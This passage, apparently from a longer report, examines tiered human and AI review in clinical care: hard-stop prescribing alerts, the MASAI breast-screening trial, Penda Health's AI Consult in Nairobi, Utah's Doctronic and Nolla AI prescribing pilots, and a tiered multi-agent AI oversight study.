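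The Boston hospital had put this pair in its second tier, where a doctor could continue after giving a reason. Several of its most frequent hard stops involved simvastatin with another drug, such as the antibiotic clarithromycin. A patient can usually stop taking simvastatin during a short course of antibiotics, so a hard stop does much less harm there. The choice to use a hard stop should depend on whether the patient can safely go without one of the drugs, as well as on how dangerous the combination is.

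### What the systematic reviews found

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on hard stops, defined as alerts that prevent an action completely or that a third party can override. According to TechTarget, the reviewers concluded that hard stops have an important role but need careful checks for harm and testing with users. One reviewed study attributed clinicians' acceptance of hard stops to how rarely the alerts appeared.

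Hard stops are almost certain to change more orders than soft ones. It is less clear whether patients benefit, and the evidence is weak even for interaction alerts in general. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total.

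Alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing, although the true effect could range from almost nothing to a fourfold increase. The odds of the targeted adverse interactions were 14% lower with alerts, but the data were compatible with anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Death rates were 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trials do not rule out a worthwhile benefit, but nobody has demonstrated one after decades of use.

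*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, another 2025 review, is more favourable. It covered 69 studies, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. But it included other kinds of alert, such as those based on laboratory results. It found especially convincing evidence in a study of doses for patients with poor kidney function. Those alerts use information about the individual patient, while a basic interaction alert responds only to two drugs being on the same list.

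The same review mentions a second case in which reducing treatment may have done harm. After a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery, surgical wound infections increased.

### Fewer alerts, and alerts chosen by AI

To test whether fewer, more relevant alerts would help, nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order during 2018 and 2019, to a system that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, staff gave 12% fewer of these combinations per 1,000 drug administrations. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, but only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the result combines the effect of removing poor alerts with the effect of introducing good ones. It also does not show whether fewer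 patients came to harm.

Machine learning can reduce the number of alerts much further. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 article, describes earlier studies of MedAware, a commercial system that looks for medication risks. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based software. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes.

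That last figure almost certainly means changes per alert, in which case the total number of changes fell to about a twelfth of what it had been. If the total had risen eightfold with a hundredth of the alerts, each alert would have been about 800 times as likely to change an order, which is possible only if fewer than about one in 800 of the old alerts had done so.

Many of the lost changes may have been unimportant, but the hospital would need to check. Its pharmacists could review a sample of orders that the old software would have flagged and the new system did not, which is the kind of below-threshold testing that US Bank abandoned.

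The article also describes a study at two academic hospitals in Boston, where MedAware generated 10,668 alerts. The existing software would not have produced 68.2% of them, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample clinically valid. MedAware seems to find different errors from those rules find, which is an argument for using it alongside a short list of the worst interactions rather than as a full replacement.

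Some filters learn from how doctors responded to past alerts, so if doctors overrode alerts about a dangerous interaction out of habit, the filter would learn to hide them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, warns that such filters may perpetuate poor decisions. The study instead uses whether the patient has already received the drug, which does not depend on whether the doctor was paying attention.

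Evidence for these filters is still limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that tiers, required reasons for overrides and machine-learning filters have each proved feasible in single-site studies.

### A way out of every hard stop

Evidence from prescribing supports the lesson from trading desks and plant alarms that warnings should be few and the most serious ones should stand out. In 2024, software at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai put 3% of the prescriptions it flagged in the mandatory tier, which is within the alarm standards' 5% target for high-priority alarms.

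Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied all 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged there that year for interactions, wrong doses and other faults. Reminders stopped 0.99% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings 54.2% and mandatory blocks 96.91%. The tiers covered different faults, so their design does not explain the whole difference. Prescriptions with the wrong dose of one nasal spray, most of them for children, made up 37% of those the system stopped.

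The hospital also let an online pharmacist approve or reject a prescription after a doctor gave a reason for ignoring a warning. If the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went through. The doctor could overrule a rejection by giving another reason.

This was quick, but only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions went to a pharmacist, and 295 of those timed out. The pharmacists disapproved of 220 of the rest, about a fifth, and doctors accepted 160 of those decisions. In Philadelphia, by contrast, the pharmacist's call had the desired effect only 13.5% of the time. One possible reason is that Shanghai's pharmacists objected only to prescriptions they thought were wrong, while the Philadelphia call applied to every order for the pair.

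A better arrangement might be a hard stop that a pharmacist or senior doctor can release within minutes. The trading rules described earlier allow a similar exception, and the definition Powers and colleagues used already includes this kind of hard stop. Neither the Philadelphia trial nor the Shanghai study tested it, and it would work only if a pharmacist or senior doctor were available at night.

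The hospital would also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. For phenelzine with dextroamphetamine, the block should stay in place, because a dangerous rise in blood pressure can come on quickly. With warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the bleeding risk usually builds over days, and hospital staff can easily monitor clotting. The software could therefore release that order at once and require a pharmacist to review it the same day. Where a block stays in place, the software should alert someone if the patient has had neither the drug nor a substitute within a few hours, since two of the delays in Philadelphia lasted three days.

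## Clinical AI with graded review: breast screening, primary care and prescription renewals

Prescribing alerts apply fixed rules to a decision a doctor has already made. Some newer clinical AI systems do more of the work. One determined how many radiologists read each mammogram in a Swedish breast-screening programme. Another comments on clinicians' decisions during visits at clinics in Nairobi. A third, in Utah, recommends whether to renew a prescription and may later make that decision alone. The Swedish evidence is the strongest because it comes from a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

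### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but several countries have too few breast radiologists to keep this up, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Most second readings confirm that nothing is wrong, since standard screening finds cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that most need a second reader.

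The trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The program also gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so even the lowest tier was not fully automated.

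Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If standard screening takes exactly two readings per woman, the AI group averaged about 1.12, so roughly one woman in eight had a second reader.

| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, later analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests, first 80,033 women | 2.2% | 2.0% |
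| False positives, first 80,033 women | 1.5% | 1.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the interim analysis, in which the difference in cancers found could have been due to chance (p = 0.052). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the later analysis found a 29% increase. That is about 70 more cancers found per 50,000 women screened.

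Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel took this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

Interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, are a better test because they should become more common if single readers miss dangerous tumours. Results published in 2026 showed 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, a decrease small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had designed this comparison to show that reading with AI was no worse than the standard. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who get a correct all-clear, was 98.5% in both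 groups.

Interval cancers show what the low-risk tier missed, as below-threshold testing does for bank alerts. Screening programmes get this information without extra reviews because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, but it may take years.

### How well the score sorts

Tiered review depends on the software putting the cancers in the top tier. *Performance across different versions* tested this on past mammograms. Version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. This is close to the earlier invented example, in which a tenth of the actions contained nine tenths of the errors.

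The software was much worse at sorting interval cancers, the ones that screening had missed. It gave only 45.0% of them the top score, so more than half would have gone to a single reader. A second reader might not have found them, since some may not have been visible yet.

A newer version, 2.1, gave the top score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader, even if the hospital keeps the same routing rule. MASAI's results apply to the version it tested, and a programme that installs a different version needs to check again how it sorts the screening exams.

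Removing second readers cannot by itself explain why more cancers were detected in the AI group. Either the decision support helped, or radiologists looked more carefully at mammograms they knew were high-risk. The trial changed the routing and the support together, so it cannot separate their effects.

### Keeping radiologists independent of the AI

Decision support also makes the two readers less independent, because the same wrong suggestion can mislead both. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong AI ratings misled even very experienced radiologists. MASAI's results include any such harm that occurred during the trial, and the benefits still outweighed it.

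In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This triple reading was superior to conventional double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader*. However, it still requires two radiologists per mammogram, so it does little for a programme that is short of them.

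Loss of skill is harder to detect in a screening trial, because radiologists who use AI every day are rarely tested without it. The best warning comes from the endoscopists mentioned earlier, whose unaided detection rate fell after they got used to AI. If the same happened to radiologists, the single reader of a low-scoring mammogram would become a weaker safeguard. Readers also have most reason to expect nothing on these mammograms, and the AI is least likely to help with them. A programme could check for this by adding, unannounced, old mammograms that contained cancer but got low scores.

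### Red, yellow and green in Nairobi

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 24-hour clinics across Nairobi, uses AI to check clinicians' decisions. Its first decision-support system used decision trees to give reminders about some common conditions. These rules could not handle the variety of cases a primary care clinician sees in a day, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Penda then tried an early assistant based on a large language model. Care improved in some ways after clinicians received its feedback, but Penda wanted a tool that would step in at key decisions without causing alert fatigue.

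AI Consult gives a green, yellow or red response, with red for the most serious concerns. As with tiers in prescribing software, a clinician can move past green and save attention for red. Unlike a basic drug interaction alert, a language model can also respond to the details of a visit.

In the 2025 study of 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors than those who didn't. Measuring errors is more useful than counting accepted alerts. But many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so their health may improve much less than the error rate does.

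The same caution applies if clinicians act on more red alerts over time. The advice may be getting better, clinicians may be learning to trust it, or they may have stopped checking it. To tell these apart, someone has to judge the advice in a sample of red alerts without knowing what the clinician did.

### How Utah's AI renews a prescription

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the aim as helping patients who struggle to get renewals because of cost or a shortage of doctors. The process has four steps:

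1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription label or the pill bottle.
2. The AI checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a licensed clinician.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
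4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It must also escalate a case if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the patient may be having complications. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time, and pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI.

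Escalation avoids the main problem with the warfarin trial, where a block could leave a patient without treatment. But if the AI cannot match the patient to the prescription or read the label, the plan is to apologise and offer an e-mail address for technical support. A patient about to run out of a heart drug needs a faster way to reach a person.

### Three stages, and a disputed number

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft, sets out how physicians review prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, physicians check each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

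Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a stricter first stage than the agreement describes, with physicians checking the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement lists nine classes, so physicians would check 2,250 prescriptions. The agreement's first stage covers only 250 patients across all 192 listed drugs, or about 1.3 patients per drug if each patient renews one.

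The list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and ADHD drugs, but it includes drugs as different as vitamin E, apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. A mistake with apixaban or flecainide could be far more serious than one with a vitamin, yet all the drugs move through the stages together. Even if physicians found no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%, and the rate for any one drug would be almost unknown.

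The second stage is also somewhat uncertain. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will then sample 10% of cases, not all of them. The agreement allows the state to amend the plan in writing.

Reviewing a renewal afterwards can still protect the patient. Most harm from a routine renewal builds up over days or weeks, and the patient has usually taken the drug before. A physician who spots a problem the next day can cancel the rest of the supply.

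The third stage protects far fewer patients, because at least 90% of routine renewals go unchecked. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month and ten contain a serious mistake. A 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them about 35% of the time. Sampling can show whether ordinary performance is slipping, but it is a poor way to find rare dangerous errors. Checking more renewals for the riskiest drugs and fewer for vitamins would catch more of these errors for the same effort.

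### The first five months

Doctronic's evidence before the pilot came mostly from a different task. Its proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, with the company's founders among its authors, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The pilot's own results are less impressive but more relevant. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| AI's recommendation | Requests | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed |
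| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | 72 | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| Do not renew; pass to a physician | 28 | 19 | 9 (thought the AI overly cautious) |

When the first physician wanted more information before a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. The first physician alone considered the renewal appropriate in 91% of cases, and at least one of the two did in 97%. The second review could only raise the figure, because the second physician did not see the renewals that the first had approved and so could not find any mistakes among them.

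The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about fainting, or the patient forgot to mention it, the reviewer would not know about it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records. It compared the advantages of access with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription, which is a fair standard for the AI's overall safety. But records would also give the reviewer a source of facts that does not depend on the AI.

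According to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The slides describe the system's overcaution as good. Overcaution is the safer kind of error, but it took up a physician's time unnecessarily on about 9 of every 100 requests. Doctronic has told Fierce Healthcare that it can tune the system to approve more requests. If it did, the five-month results would no longer describe the system in use, and physicians would need to review the newly approved kinds of case from the beginning.

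About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the state thought the system's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later stages.

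### The licensing board's objections

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board also argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials answered that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it does not address the board's objection to the later stages, when the AI's questions would replace the reassessment in most cases. The AI must at least ask about effectiveness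 and side effects each time, and patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals.

The strength of the board's argument against the AI depends on how clinicians renew prescriptions now. According to Doctronic's proposal, they often do so without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions could improve on ordinary practice, even if they fall short of the reassessment the board describes. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the AI or their usual clinic could measure the difference, but Utah's agreement does not include one.

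In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) called the wider approach a flawed regulatory playbook and urged wariness, but accepted that refills could look like a modest step with some benefit for patients and doctors.

The state has since set up a working group with the board and begun an independent evaluation. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. Its initial 12-month term ran until October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to a year. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list.

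### Stricter gates for newer pilots

Utah's later agreements correct some of these weaknesses. In October the state announced a pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI scores acne from facial photographs and can prescribe any of eight creams and gels. Unlike Doctronic's system, Nolla's issues first prescriptions as well as renewals.

| Stage | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
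| Review before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Continuing sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

Nolla must also meet two conditions before it moves to the next stage, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Physicians must agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, and it must not miss any "hard stop", a condition that requires sending the patient to a physician.

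Doctronic's renewals would fail the first condition if only the first physician's approval counted (91%) and pass if either physician's did (97%). A threshold is therefore of little use until the agreement defines whose approval counts. The second condition is strict, but a system could easily pass it by luck. One that missed a hard stop in 1 of every 100 patients on average would still have a 37% chance of missing none in the first 100.

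Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This makes the review more independent than one run entirely by the company.

August AI, which plans to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, will start with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Another company, Legion, excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines from its psychiatric renewal pilot. Its AI must pass the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Both companies' tiers take severity into account, unlike Doctronic's single list.

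### What US law still requires

Neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening, and the agency's position could change.

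A state can waive only its own rules. Holland & Knight note that the federal prescription requirement, federal rules on controlled substances and the FDA's authority over medical devices still apply. Utah's waivers also leave the professional standard of care unchanged, and an injured patient can still sue. About 40 states have passed laws on how clinicians may use AI in care.

These arrangements can make human involvement look greater than it is. Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name even when no person wrote it. Doctronic's renewals also have a named prescriber, whom Utah has agreed not to discipline merely for relying on the AI in this role. Naming a clinician gives a pharmacist someone to contact but does not by itself catch errors, so h in the review rule is zero unless that clinician or someone else looks at the case.

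The way Medicare pays for clinical software could also encourage less human review. In July 2026 the federal agency that runs Medicare proposed a separate payment category for software-based clinical services, beginning with 21 billing codes in 2027. Holland & Knight warns that paying for each use could increase use and spending without a clear link to patients' health, since running the software once more costs very little. Human review adds a cost for each case reviewed, so a company paid a fixed fee per case would earn more by doing less review.

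### AI agents as the first reviewers

Software could do some of this reviewing. Doctronic's plan already includes a second AI that checks every conversation with a patient. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a hierarchy of AI reviewers with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist.

The system first chooses which roles a case needs and assigns them to three tiers. Each agent rates the risk, states its confidence and recommends whether to escalate. The case can go to the next tier if any agent recommends escalation or the tier agrees on it. The higher tier may accept the case or send it back with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and gives the answer. The system can also ask a human clinician for help.

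This arrangement beat the alternatives, including single models and groups of agents that debate, on four of five medical safety benchmarks. With one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it led on all five. It scored 62.0% on sorting patients by urgency, compared with 57.1% for the next best. Two of the other leads were smaller than the variation between runs.

Removing the lowest tier did the most damage, and the more capable models gave better results there than at the top, probably because a higher tier can examine only the cases that reach it. US Bank's investigators likewise could not examine transactions that the software never flagged. A hospital that saves money by giving the first check to its weakest model may therefore do more harm than if it used that model at a higher tier.

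The agents often escalated cases to a human even when their confidence was high, and they had rated most of these cases as high or critical risk. Escalating by severity makes sense when a person has time to respond, and it avoids relying entirely on the model's ability to detect its own mistakes.

In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy at sorting patients by urgency from 40% to 60%, but four answers in ten were still wrong. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a higher score would not show whether the tiers are independent. Agents with different job titles can miss the same errors if one model plays all the roles, much as three bank employees with the same training all approved the Revlon payment. The benchmarks also have known answers and no waiting patients, so they cannot show whether a clinician would respond to an escalation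 in time.
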